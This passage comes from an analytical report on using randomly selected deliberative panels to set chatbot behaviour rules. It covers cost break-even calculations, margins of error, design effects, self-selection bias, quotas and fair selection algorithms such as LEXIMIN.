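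The break-even point is easy to write down. Let c be the extra cost of the panel's judgment, d the chance that it changes the model's behaviour for the better, and n the number of conversations affected. The judgment pays for itself if the average benefit per affected conversation is at least

v = c / (d × n).

If a judgment costs £11,600 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing an improvement, the improvement has to be worth about 12p per conversation to break even if it affects a million conversations, and about £12 if it affects ten thousand. By this calculation, panels look worthwhile for a popular chatbot, as long as the judgment carries over to other conversations.

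The value of d is harder to know. A panel may reach the same answer as the crowd, in which case the developer has paid mainly for reassurance. A simple test is to have members judge the cases privately before the learning phase and again at the end. At three minutes each, 45 cases would take a little over two hours, a noticeable but manageable part of a 30-hour panel. Comparing the answers would show how often deliberation changed members' minds, but not whether they were right to change them.

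The developer also needs to compare the panel with informed individuals, which is a fairer test than comparing it with hurried crowdworkers. It could pay 100 people to read the same briefing, watch the same witnesses on video and think about each case alone for 20 minutes. At £12 an hour for 30 hours, each person would receive £360, or £8 for each of 45 judgments. Pay would total £36,000, plus the cost of recruiting people and making the materials. Information alone may improve judgments, since Skywork's annotators gave better labels when they could look things up. If informed individuals reached the same conclusions as a panel, there would be little reason to pay another £108 per vote for facilitated discussion.

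A panel might still be worth paying for because people may accept a contested rule more readily if a randomly selected group chose it after hearing the arguments than if it came from annotators filling in forms for a company. Testing whether a reward model predicts preferences more accurately can't measure that benefit.

A judgment also loses value if people's views soon change. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion on AI changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Deliberated judgments may be more stable, since people have already heard the main objections, but a developer would have to call panel members back months later to find out. If the answers last one year instead of five, the developer has to spread the panel's cost over fewer conversations.

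### Can developers afford it?

Few university teams could spend half a million pounds on one panel. At 60p a label, all 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset would cost about £100,000. Large developers, by contrast, may already have so much preference data that more of the same adds little.

At 60p each, £520,000 would buy about 870,000 crowd labels. If a developer already had a million comparisons, all relevant to every prompt, the extra labels would raise the ceiling on training gains from about 5.4σ to 5.5σ, or 2%, by the formula from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias. A panel's few hundred decisions would add even less if they counted only as additional labels. But this developer would lose little by giving up the crowd labels, so the panel's decisions wouldn't need to be very valuable to be the better purchase.

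Developers seldom publish what they spend on human data, so it is hard to say what share of the budget a panel would take. A £520,000 panel would take 5% of a £10.4 million budget, which is enough to buy 416,000 expert labels at £25 each. A developer that buys expert judgments on that scale can afford one panel. OpenAI's grants also suggest what a company may be willing to spend on public input. OpenAI awarded "$100,000 to 10 teams", which comes to $1 million if each team received the full amount. That is in the same range as the budget of a British assembly, although the money funded ten experiments rather than one panel.

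The cost rises quickly if the developer wants to cover every contested case. At 20 minutes per case, with one group judging each case, three panels could judge CoVal's 986 prompts for about £1.6 million. Using three groups per case would take seven panels and £3.6 million, and using the full panel for every case would take 22 panels and £11.4 million. At two hours per case, even the one-group plan would need 15 panels and cost £7.8 million.

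A developer could save money by asking the crowd first and sending a panel only the cases on which people split. But the panel would then never see cases where a large majority of the crowd shares the same mistaken first reaction. Sending the panel a small random sample of the uncontroversial cases would show how often this happens. Using a tenth of the panel's 450 places for this check would cost about £52,000.

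## How precisely a small panel measures public judgment

Even if organisers could pick people at random from the whole population and everyone they picked came, a panel of the usual size would measure public opinion only roughly. In practice, most people turn the invitation down, but assuming perfect selection makes it easier to see how much error comes from chance and discussion alone.

### Chance

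Before its members start talking, a panel is a small survey. If a share p of the public prefers answer B, and the organisers draw n people at random, then in about 95% of draws the share of the panel that prefers B will be within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p. This is the margin of error. If each vote counts as 1 or 0, a single vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent votes has a variance n times smaller. The square root converts this into a typical error, called the standard error, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

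Spada and Peixoto apply the formula to a panel of 40, the median size in the OECD's database. If 60% of the public supports a policy, the margin of error is about 15 points, so most such panels would start with between 45% and 75% of members in favour. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is at least 11 points for the three-quarters of panels in the database that have fewer than 78 members. It is about 10 points for a panel of 100 and 3 points for the thousand members that Dahl proposed. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

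Sampling error in a small panel's votes carries over to a reward model trained on them. If 60% of the public prefers one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.4 between the two. A panel that favors the same answer by only 45% gives a gap of −0.2, and one that favors it by 75% gives 1.1. Training on the first panel could therefore teach the model to prefer the less popular answer, and training on the second could teach it a gap almost three times the true one.

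The developer often mainly wants to know which answer has majority support. The table shows how often a random panel would fail to produce a majority for answer B before any discussion, counting a tie as a failure.

| Members | 55% of the public prefers B | 60% prefers B | 70% prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 15% |
| 40 | 32% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 18% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

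The row for ten members applies when a single small group decides each case. If 60% of the public prefers B, more than a third of such groups would start without a majority for B.

The size of the population hardly matters. The formula has no term for it, and the exact version only multiplies the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population. For 100 people from a town of 20,000, this reduces the margin by a quarter of one per cent, and for a whole country the reduction is negligible. A company with users all over the world can therefore estimate their overall opinion without an especially large panel, but it needs one to estimate what users in each country think.

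Asking a panel of 40 to judge 45 cases instead of one doesn't make it more representative either, because the same 40 people judge every case. If the panel happens to include too many people who distrust chatbots, it will probably lean towards caution on the mother's will and on every similar case. A reward model trained on all its votes would learn this lean as if it were public opinion.

### Subgroups and missing views

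For a subgroup's margin, n is the number of panel members in that subgroup. If 10 members of a 40-person panel are over 65, the margin for that group is about 31 points. With 25 such members on a panel of 100, it is about 20 points.

Comparisons between subgroups are harder still, because both figures are uncertain. With 50 men and 50 women, the margin on the difference is also about 20 points. If 60% of the women and 45% of the men want a chatbot to refuse to write the daughter's letter, the difference could easily be chance. The balanced parts of Community Alignment have about 440 people per country. Even if these were random samples, the margin for a minority that makes up a tenth of one country would be about 15 points.

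Some views will be missing altogether. If a share q of the public holds a view, the chance that nobody on a panel of n people holds it is

(1 − q)^n.

A randomly drawn panel may include nobody who holds a particular minority view. If 1% of people hold the view, the chance of this is 37% on a panel of 100 and 67% on a panel of 40. If 5% hold it, the chance is less than 1% on a panel of 100 and 13% on a panel of 40. A panel would need about 300 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from a 1% minority.

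When a panel of 100 splits into ten groups, someone with a rare view sits in only one of them, and the other nine may never hear it. Even a view that a tenth of the public holds will be missing from 35% of groups of ten. People who are present may also keep quiet. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one online deliberative poll, an average of 28% of the people in a room said nothing about a given proposal.

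The calculation also assumes that each view belongs to particular people. Some theorists want a panel to represent different ways of framing an issue as well as different people. *What Would Dahl Say?*, which discusses deliberative polls, raises the problem of how organisers could be sure that all the relevant framings had come up. There is no register of framings to sample at random, as there is of people. In practice, organisers can look for likely gaps and invite witnesses to fill them. If no panel member has ever felt pressure from relatives over a will, for example, they can invite someone who has, so that the panel hears the argument, although the witness doesn't vote.

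### How discussion breaks the formula

The margin of error applies to the opinions members hold before discussion. Spada and Peixoto use "input representativeness" for how closely these opinions match the population's. Output representativeness is how closely the panel's conclusion matches the one the population would reach if it went through the same process. Nobody can check this directly, because the population never goes through the process.

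The simple formula doesn't work for output representativeness, because the votes are no longer independent. A larger sample tends to cancel out independent errors, but not errors that a whole group shares. If one forceful member persuades nine others that the chatbot should refuse, all ten vote the same way for what may be a single reason.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each of a few villages. They measure how alike people in a group are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is roughly the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, knowing which group someone was in is no help in guessing their answer. If ρ is 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer. For groups of m people, the variance of the overall result is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of

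1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of members by it gives the number of independent people who would provide the same precision. With ten groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 members provide the same precision as about 53 independent people.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people | Margin at an even split |
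|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 85 | 10.6 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 69 | 11.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 13.5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27 | 18.9 points |

Adding people to each group soon does little to improve precision. A panel of k groups can never be more precise than a sample of k/ρ independent people, however large the groups are. With ten groups and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 100 people.

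This calculation assumes the small groups are independent, which is fairly reasonable for a deliberative poll but less so for a citizens' assembly, where the groups hear the same witnesses, report back to the full room and finally vote on the same text. Spada and Peixoto therefore compare a whole assembly with a single cluster in a clustered trial, an experiment in which researchers assign entire schools or villages to a treatment. Here the treatment is the deliberative process, and an assembly's conclusion may differ from what that process would produce on average because of who happened to be in the room and how the conversation went. Adding members improves input representativeness but does not increase the number of clusters.

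Suppose that, for these reasons alone, the final results of otherwise identical assemblies would vary with a standard deviation of five points. The total margin at an even split would then be

1.96 × √(0.05² + 0.25/n).

The margin of error is about 14 points for an assembly of 100 and still about 10 points for an assembly of 1,000, where the simple formula gives 3. Adding more members would not bring it below 9.8 points.

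According to Spada and Peixoto, trial researchers usually reduce this kind of error more by adding clusters than by enlarging them, which supports running several independent panels. They allow an exception if every cluster would respond in nearly the same way. A simple process with a very large and representative sample, such as a deliberative poll, might meet that condition, but they say this needs more research.

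### How large group effects are

The ρ of 0.1 and the five points above are only illustrations. Spada and Peixoto knew of no attempt to combine several independent minipublics, so there is little direct evidence of how much whole panels differ from one another. The evidence about small groups within a panel is better.

Goyal and colleagues examined a 2021 deliberative poll in which 617 participants from 38 American post-secondary institutions discussed political, climate and economic reforms. The online platform assigned people at random to 116 rooms. The researchers had a language model rate 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). They compared the average rating in each room with the change in its members' average opinion, measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

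If one room's statements were half a unit more supportive than another's, its average opinion shifted an extra 0.8 points in favour, after allowing for members' prior opinions. Among people who hadn't spoken about the proposal, the difference was 0.6 points. The link was stronger in rooms where speakers backed up their views with examples, but new arguments made no clear difference.

All the rooms had the same briefing, so the result suggests that a room's conclusion depends partly on what its members happen to say. It doesn't prove this, because some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and only reported the change in the discussion. Goyal and colleagues also couldn't rule out the influence of particular personalities. The ratings were noisy too. Four human raters judged 40 of the statements, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. Averaging the ratings across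 a room reduces this noise.

Group effects could be worse than random if they pushed every group in the same direction, such as towards the opinions of its richer or better-educated members. Evidence from 372 small groups in 21 earlier deliberative polls is reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spread of opinion within a group shrank by an average of only 0.013. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, and towards the initial views of their more advantaged members slightly less than half the time.

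An average shift close to zero can hide large shifts in individual groups, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Most would cancel in a deliberative poll with a hundred groups, but a citizens' jury that meets as a single group has no other groups to offset its shift. Juries and assemblies, which produce a joint text, probably also put more pressure on members to go along with the majority, so results from deliberative polls may understate group effects in juries and assemblies.

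The most relevant results for chatbots come from Meta's 2023 deliberative poll on generative AI, which had 1,529 participants in four countries. Goyal and colleagues compared them with a control group of 1,094 people who only filled in the questionnaires. Among participants, disagreement, measured by variance, fell on 40 of the 44 questions, and the median change was a 9% drop. But it also fell by 6% in the control group, so answering the same questions twice may explain much of the change.

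The order of participants from least to most favourable also changed. On a typical question, two randomly chosen participants who differed beforehand had a 66% chance of being in the same order afterwards, compared with 69% in the control group. (These percentages were converted from Kendall's τ, a measure of how well a ranking is preserved, which was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group.) A developer therefore can't reproduce deliberated judgments by taking an ordinary survey and moving everyone's answer by the same amount.

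Group effects probably depend on the topic. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes an experiment within a deliberative poll in the New Haven area. The discussions, rather than the briefing or casual conversation, caused most of the change in opinion on whether local towns should share tax revenue. They had less effect on opinions about a proposed airport expansion, probably because people had already talked about it a great deal. Few people have discussed whether a chatbot should help someone change her mother's will. If discussion changes opinions more on unfamiliar questions like this one, different groups could also diverge more.

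Good rules for discussion may reduce the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä put people into groups with either similar or mixed views on immigration. Under deliberative rules, people with anti-immigrant views became more tolerant, even when everyone in their group had started on the same side.

A developer could estimate ρ for its own panel by giving every group the same cases. Suppose that ten groups of ten judge a case on which the panel as a whole splits evenly, and that the share preferring answer B varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 points. Chance alone would produce about 16 points. In terms of variance, this is 400 against 250, so

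ρ = (400/250 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.07,

and the 100 members are worth about 63 independent people. An estimate from one case would be very rough, but averaging over 45 cases would improve it. It would still leave out the influence of anything that all the groups shared, such as a particularly persuasive probate lawyer.

### Lafont's objection and Fishkin's reply

Even a perfectly precise measure of deliberated judgment might not represent the public. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued since 2015 that it does not. According to Spada and Peixoto, her argument applies even to a panel whose members match the population exactly at the start, because once they change their minds, their decision no longer reflects the population's preferences. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Lafont concludes that letting minipublics make political decisions would make the system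 as a whole less democratic, although she supports some other uses for them.

Fishkin replies that a minipublic is meant to show what the whole public would think under good conditions, not what it thinks now. He and his colleagues describe its result this way in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025). The people who weren't invited are part of that public, and a random sample includes them in the sense that any of them could have been chosen. Fishkin's best examples are cases where opinion changed for a clear reason. In a 2011 Japanese deliberative poll, support for moving to private pension accounts fell from 69% to 29% after participants considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. Fishkin thinks a government should prefer the second figure, because the first mostly reflected headlines.

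The reply depends on output representativeness, which a single small panel can't establish. It is more convincing for a large deliberative poll, such as the 2021 poll on climate and energy that Fishkin and his colleagues analyse. That poll had 962 participants in 104 small groups, and opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals. If ρ was 0.1, the participants gave as much information as about 530 independent people, with a margin of about 4 points at an even split. This estimate ignores any influences the groups shared, but the margin is still far smaller than a jury could achieve.

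More precision doesn't answer Lafont's objection, however. If 60% of the public wants a chatbot to write the daughter's letter, but only 30% of a panel still does after hearing from the lawyer and the hospice nurse, a model that follows the panel will refuse a request that most people think it should accept. Those people might agree with the panel if they had heard the same testimony, but they haven't, and a company would be overruling them based on a prediction that they would change their minds.

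Asking the public to approve the panel's conclusions wouldn't necessarily help. Lafont points out that people who don't know about a panel's deliberations or reasons would vote on their uninformed opinions, which could cancel out the panel's benefit. Fishkin and his colleagues suggest publicising the reasons through the media or organising deliberation for the wider public. A chatbot could also explain the panel's reasons when it declines a user's request, so that she can disagree with them even though she can't change the rule.

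Lafont's objection is mainly about power, so it applies less when a panel only advises. A developer can reduce the problem by publishing the members' opinions from before and after deliberation and explaining why it followed one set rather than the other. It should also avoid claiming that "the public" wants a rule when it means that the public might want the rule after a week of briefings.

### Using an 80% majority as a safety margin

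Some supporters of minipublics try to allow for sampling error by requiring a large majority, usually about 80%. If 80% of a panel supports a recommendation, they argue, even an error of 30 points would still mean that half the public supports it. Several well-known guides, including the OECD's, recommend this threshold, but Spada and Peixoto found that the guides base it on other reasons, such as the value of broad agreement.

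The rule protects well against chance. If the public is evenly split, the probability that at least 32 of 40 randomly chosen people will be on a given side is about one in 11,000. Group effects that vary from panel to panel with a standard deviation of ten percentage points raise that probability to about one in a hundred, which many organisers would still accept.

However, the rule blocks many popular proposals. If 75% of the public would support a proposal, a random panel of 40 will reach the threshold only 30% of the time. If 60% would support it, the panel will almost never reach it. Spada and Peixoto worry that the rule favours the status quo and rewards shallow agreement, and that people who expect to lose may stop taking part. They admit there is no evidence from real assemblies that the rule has made recommendations less radical, and much of the research they cite on participation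 is about elections.

Their most serious objection is that a large majority can't make up for an argument that nobody made. Suppose a panel lacks the kind of person who would have persuaded everyone to choose option B. The members might then support option A almost unanimously. The result would easily pass the threshold but still be wrong, in the sense that a more representative panel would have chosen B.

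The rule is also harder to use for AI training, because a parliament can leave the law alone when an assembly fails to agree, but a chatbot has to give the daughter some kind of answer. If 70% of the panel wants it to decline and the current model writes the letter, an 80% rule leaves that behaviour in place. Whoever chose the default then has the final say. The rule makes more sense where one option is clearly safer than the other. For instance, a developer might require 80% support before it allows an agent to take an irreversible action without asking.

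### Which uses can tolerate the error

Spada and Peixoto describe the acceptable margin of error as a political choice rather than a statistical one. It depends on what the developer wants from the panel. When the answer to a yes-or-no question is lopsided, a large margin can be acceptable. If 80% of a panel of 100 wants a chatbot to refuse a request, and ρ is 0.1, the margin is about 11 points, so the true figure could be as low as 69% without changing the decision.

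A close vote is much less useful. If the same panel splits 52 to 48, the public could easily lean the other way. Choosing the less popular answer would disappoint only a few more people than choosing the other, so the mistake might not matter much, but it could matter a great deal if one side has more at stake. Someone who wants the letter written may be mildly annoyed by a refusal, while someone who opposes it may be thinking of a frail relative who lost her home. When the vote is this close, the developer is better off recording that the panel was divided and looking for a response both sides can accept than treating a four-point lead as decisive.

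Rankings need more precision than single decisions because they must put every pair of neighbouring items in the right order, even though support for the two is close. Suppose a developer asks which principle should take priority, and 30% of the public would choose honesty, 25% kindness and 20% respect for the user's wishes. About 30% of random panels of 40 would put kindness ahead of honesty, compared with fewer than 2% of panels of 1,000.

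Small panels are better at finding arguments than at estimating how many people agree with them. A panel of 100 has a 99% chance of including someone from a 5% minority, and a single member can point out a problem that everyone else has missed, even if the panel's votes are too imprecise to show how common the concern is.

Measuring the views of subgroups requires the most members. A margin of error of five points takes about 385 people when opinion is evenly split, so a developer that wanted this precision for ten separate subgroups would need about 3,850 members, before allowing for any group effects. At Climate Assembly UK's cost per member, that would come to more than £18 million.

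## Who accepts the invitation, and what quotas and weights can correct

People who accept an invitation may hold different views from those who decline, and adding seats does not reduce the error this causes.

### How many people accept

Spada and Peixoto define the acceptance rate as the share of people contacted who agree to join the pool from which organisers draw a panel. The OECD's database includes a rate for 343 minipublics. The median is 4%, nine in ten are below 11%, and only four are above 40%. About half the entries have no rate, so it is unclear how typical these 343 are.

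The rate also depends on how organisers count. For a British citizens' assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people. Of these, 2,742 (55%) expressed interest in principle, but only 1,155 (23%) agreed to enter the pool. When invitations go to households, the rate depends on whether organisers count letters or people. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters and got about 1,700 volunteers, a rate of 5.7%. But anyone in the household aged 16 or over could volunteer, and *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the letters reached 60,000 people, which lowers the rate to 2.9%.

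Some organisers get acceptance rates much higher than the median. The rates below come from Spada and Peixoto and from Jacquet's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017). Jacquet warns that organisers calculate these rates in very different ways.

| Minipublic | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Three Belgian panels, 2011–2015 | About 3% |
| Ontario, assembly on electoral reform | 5.7% |
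| British Columbia, assembly on electoral reform | 7.4% |
| Two Irish assemblies | 7.5% and 10% |
| Bologna | 17.5% |
| British citizens' juries | Usually about 20% |
| Deliberative polls | About 20% |
| Eleven local juries in Spain | 29.7% on average |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 30% |
| Georgia | 44% |

Georgia and Italy had high acceptance rates despite having almost no experience of citizens' assemblies. Shorter events often have higher rates, but the rate was about 3% for each of Jacquet's three Belgian panels, which lasted one day, one weekend and three weekends. For the one-weekend panel, volunteers called 115 randomly chosen telephone numbers, and three people came. The other 44 participants had heard about it from friends, family or advertisements.

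### Who declines

Jacquet interviewed people who had turned down one of the Belgian panels and found six kinds of reason. Some wanted to focus on their private lives, felt they weren't competent to discuss politics, or disliked speaking at public meetings. Others couldn't make the dates, felt alienated from politics, or expected politicians to ignore the result. In an American study that Jacquet cites, people with little interest in taking part most often chose similar explanations: they didn't know enough, were too busy, disliked conflict, or thought the discussion wouldn't lead to a binding decision.

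People who accept the invitation are, on average, better educated, older and more often male than the population. They are also more interested in politics and more confident that they can influence it. One forum in Louisiana attracted people with more moderate views. These differences are smaller than among people who take part in traditional political activities, so random invitation does make participants somewhat more representative.

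For a panel on chatbots, though, some of the reasons for declining could matter a great deal. A woman nursing her dying mother can't easily give up four days to discuss whether a chatbot should help someone change a will. A person who thinks AI companies only want good publicity may see no point in advising them.

### From acceptance to bias

Self-selection only biases a panel if acceptance is related to opinion. Suppose each person accepts with some probability q, and let y be 1 if that person wants the chatbot to write the daughter's letter and 0 otherwise. The share of supporters in the pool will differ from their share of the public by about

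Cov(q, y) / q̄,

where q̄ is the average acceptance probability. The covariance is the average of q × y minus the product of their separate averages, and it is zero if supporters and opponents accept at the same rate.

If the public is evenly split, and supporters accept at 5% and opponents at 3%, the average of q × y is 2.5%. The product of the averages is 4% × 50%, or 2%. The bias is therefore 0.5% / 4%, or 12.5 percentage points. Inviting 5,000 people from each side would produce 250 supporters and 150 opponents, so 62.5% of the volunteers would be supporters.

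The panel's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a panel drawn at random from this pool will have 62.5% supporters on average, whether it has 40 members or 4,000. However large the panel, its typical error will be at least as big as that of a random sample of 16 members of the public. Half the pool will favour writing the letter when only 37.5% of the public does.

The bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' acceptance rates, so higher rates don't necessarily reduce it. Rates of 50% and 30% would produce the same pool. But a high overall rate limits how large the bias can be. If 80% of an evenly split public accepts, supporters can't exceed 62.5% of the pool even if all of them accept. If only 4% accepts, supporters could fill the whole pool.

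Organisers seldom know how acceptance varies with opinion, because people who decline don't fill in the questionnaire. Climate Assembly UK offers some evidence, because it asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change. Only four people in the pool of volunteers were "not at all concerned", while a proportional panel of 110 would have had six or seven. This implies that the group made up about 6% of the public but only 0.2% of the pool. With only four volunteers the estimate is rough, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

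There is some evidence of the same problem with AI. According to OpenAI, some of the teams it funded to experiment with public input found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave in general. A developer that recruits online may therefore overestimate public approval of its chatbot.

A biased panel may also fail to persuade people outside it. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a survey experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a minipublic could make a decision seem considerably more legitimate, but even a minor bias in the panel's make-up substantially reduced this gain, and larger biases could remove it.

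### People the invitation never reaches

Even official population lists can leave out immigrants, homeless people, residents of informal settlements and people who don't vote. Britain and the United States have no population register, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). German organisers choose municipalities first and then residents, with separate draws for 42 combinations of federal state and municipality size. The Global Assembly used satellite images to spread its invitations at random, which helps where no good list exists.

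A developer can easily draw a sample from its list of users, but that list leaves out people who don't use the chatbot and are still affected by what it does. The mother whose will is at stake, for example, may never have opened an account. Sampling conversations instead of accounts would add another bias, because someone who has 50 conversations a day would be 50 times as likely to be invited as someone who has one.

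### Quotas

Quotas can correct a bias that comes from a trait the organisers have recorded. Suppose half the public has a degree, and 6% of graduates accept the invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. Graduates then make up three-quarters of the pool. If 70% of graduates and 30% of other people want the chatbot to write the letter, 60% of the pool will be in favour, even though the public is evenly split. Giving half the seats to each group brings the expected share back to 50%.

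But suppose that half of each group is in favour, and that supporters in both groups accept at 5% and opponents at 3%. A panel with a quota for education will then have the right number of graduates but still be 62.5% in favour. Quotas work only if people who accept think like people with the same recorded traits who decline. Jacquet's interviews give reason to doubt this, because some people decline out of a dislike of public meetings, which no census records.

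Organisers can also set quotas for opinions. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a panel of 100 on climate change, where 18% of the public but only 5% of the pool is "not very concerned". With a pool of 1,000 people and 18 seats for this group, each of its 50 volunteers has a 36% chance of a seat, compared with less than 9% for everyone else. This gives people a reason to lie about their opinions, which organisers can't check. Someone who isn't very concerned about climate change but is willing to spend several weekends discussing it may also be unlike most people in that group.

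A developer could likewise reserve seats for people who distrust AI. It would first need to know how many such people there are, which requires a survey that gets answers from people who would decline to join a panel.

Quotas for single traits don't guarantee the right mixture of traits. A panel can have enough women and enough young people but hardly any young women. Spada and Peixoto calculate how many seats it would take to include every combination of age, income, education, location and gender. With five equal groups for each of the first four and two for gender, the answer is

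5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250.

If one of the four traits includes a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, its factor rises from 5 to 10 and the panel needs 2,500 members. Even then, many combinations would have only one member, who couldn't represent everyone with that combination. With 50 seats, organisers could combine age, education and gender (5 × 5 × 2) and balance the other traits only loosely.

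A panel needs this many seats only if organisers want to guarantee a member from every combination of traits. If everyone had the same chance of a seat, each combination would get its proportional share on average, though a particular panel might miss some. But the calculation shows that meeting a quota for each trait does not make a panel of 40 or 100 reflect the public on every combination.

Organisers also have to choose the traits. For the question about the will, having cared for a parent might matter more than where someone lives, but few organisers would think to ask about it.

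### Choosing a panel from the pool

Many different panels may satisfy the same quotas, but they can be hard to find. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that even deciding whether a suitable panel exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Older programs chose members one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would break a quota later. They usually found a panel, but some volunteers had almost no chance of being selected.

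*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEXIMIN, a program that raises the lowest chance anyone in the pool has of being selected as far as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. Suppose Anna and Beth are women with degrees, Cara is a woman without one, Dan is a man with a degree, and Ed is a man without one. The organisers have two seats to fill and want one man and one woman, one of them a graduate and the other not.

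1. The program starts with a panel that meets the quotas, such as Anna and Ed. If this were the only option, Beth, Cara and Dan would have no chance.
2. It looks for another valid panel that would help the people with the lowest chances, and adds Cara and Dan. A coin toss between the two panels gives four people a 50% chance, but Beth still has none.
3. It adds Beth and Ed. The fairest lottery now gives each panel a one-in-three chance.
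4. No other valid panel exists, so the program stops and draws one of the three at random.

Anna, Beth, Cara and Dan each have a 33% chance of a seat, and Ed has 67%. Equal chances would be 40% each, but the quotas make that impossible. Anna and Beth can each serve only with Ed, and he can serve only with one of them, so his chance is always the sum of theirs. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) makes the general point that chances can't be exactly equal when organisers have to reverse a skew in the pool.

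A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, but a fairly small set of them is always enough for the fairest lottery. The program stops when no further panel would improve the result.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the older program on data from ten real panels. In nine of them, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In the largest pool, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03% to 2.6%, where the average was 6.4%. The older program gave the lowest chances to people with several traits that were overrepresented in the pool.

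The program also makes it easier to hold the draw in public. For a panel in Michigan, organisers prepared 1,000 possible panels, numbered them from 000 to 999, and picked one by drawing three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them. Such openness might have stopped the recruiter in Ireland who filled seven places on the Citizens' Assembly from personal contacts.

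Another reasonable aim is to give every panel that meets the quotas, rather than every person, the same chance of being chosen, an approach that *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) examines. If Finn, another man without a degree, joins the example, there are five valid panels: Anna or Beth with Ed or Finn, and Cara with Dan. Choosing uniformly among them gives Cara and Dan a 20% chance each and everyone else 40%, while LEXIMIN would give all six people 33%. One advantage of the uniform choice is that organisers decide only the quotas, so nobody can accuse them of picking a measure of fairness that suits them.

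Both methods are fair to volunteers, but neither brings in the views of people who declined. If 62.5% of the volunteer pool supports writing the letter, and support is unrelated to the traits the quotas cover, panels will also average 62.5% in favour.

### Estimating who would have accepted

The 2020 method from Flanigan and colleagues is intended to equalise the chance of reaching the panel across the whole population, including people who are unlikely to volunteer. To reach the panel, a person has to receive a letter, accept, and then be selected from the volunteers. If a volunteer's chance of selection is proportional to 1/q, where q is that person's probability of accepting, the overall chance of reaching the panel does not depend on q.

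Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people from a group that accepts at 5% and 10,000 from a group that accepts at 1%. They get 500 volunteers from the first group and 100 from the second. To fill 50 seats, they give each volunteer from the first group a 5% chance of selection and each volunteer from the second a 25% chance. Each group then gets 25 seats on average, and everyone invited had the same 0.25% chance of getting a seat.

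Organisers don't know each person's q, so they have to estimate it. Flanigan and colleagues used the formula

q = β₀ × β(age) × β(education) × …,

with one factor for each recorded trait. For Climate Assembly UK, they estimated the baseline β₀ at 8.8%. If someone's age group had a factor of 0.7 and their level of education a factor of 0.5, and nothing else mattered, their q would be about 3.1%.

To estimate the factors that affect acceptance, Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers with 1,915 people from the European Social Survey. They needed the survey because a large group that rarely accepts and a small group that often does can produce the same number of volunteers. They found that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to accept. The lowest estimated probability of accepting (q) for anyone in the pool was 0.78%.

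With these estimates, every category in the main analysis came within one seat of its proportional share on average. In a simulated population of 60 million, people's chances of joining the panel were close to equal, while under an older program they ranged from less than half to 1.3 times the ideal. But the simulation assumed the estimated probabilities were correct, so it tested only the selection method.

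The estimates are right only if acceptance depends on the recorded traits alone and each trait affects it separately. Everyone must also have some chance of accepting, since no adjustment can represent people who never do. The method was least able to help with concern about climate change, the opinion most relevant to the assembly. The main analysis left it out because the pool had too few unconcerned people to fill their share of the seats. Flanigan and colleagues say the organisers would have needed to send many more letters to fill those seats.

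### Replacing people who drop out

A panel can become less representative after the draw because some of the people selected don't turn up. According to *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, only 70% of those selected turned up for one of the Belgian panels, 63% for the British Columbia assembly and 52% for a Dutch one.

*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people without permanent housing dropped out more often. People with less money find it harder to attend when they fall ill or lose their childcare at the last minute. If a panel of 40 has ten young members, and 30% of them drop out compared with 10% of the other members, young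 people's share falls from 25% to 21%.

Most organisers keep some alternates. Some choose a second panel and pay its members to attend on the first day, while others add seats for groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues use records of earlier panels to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their program simulates many possible sets of dropouts, then finds the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, it kept panels closer to their quotas than common methods did, with fewer alternates.

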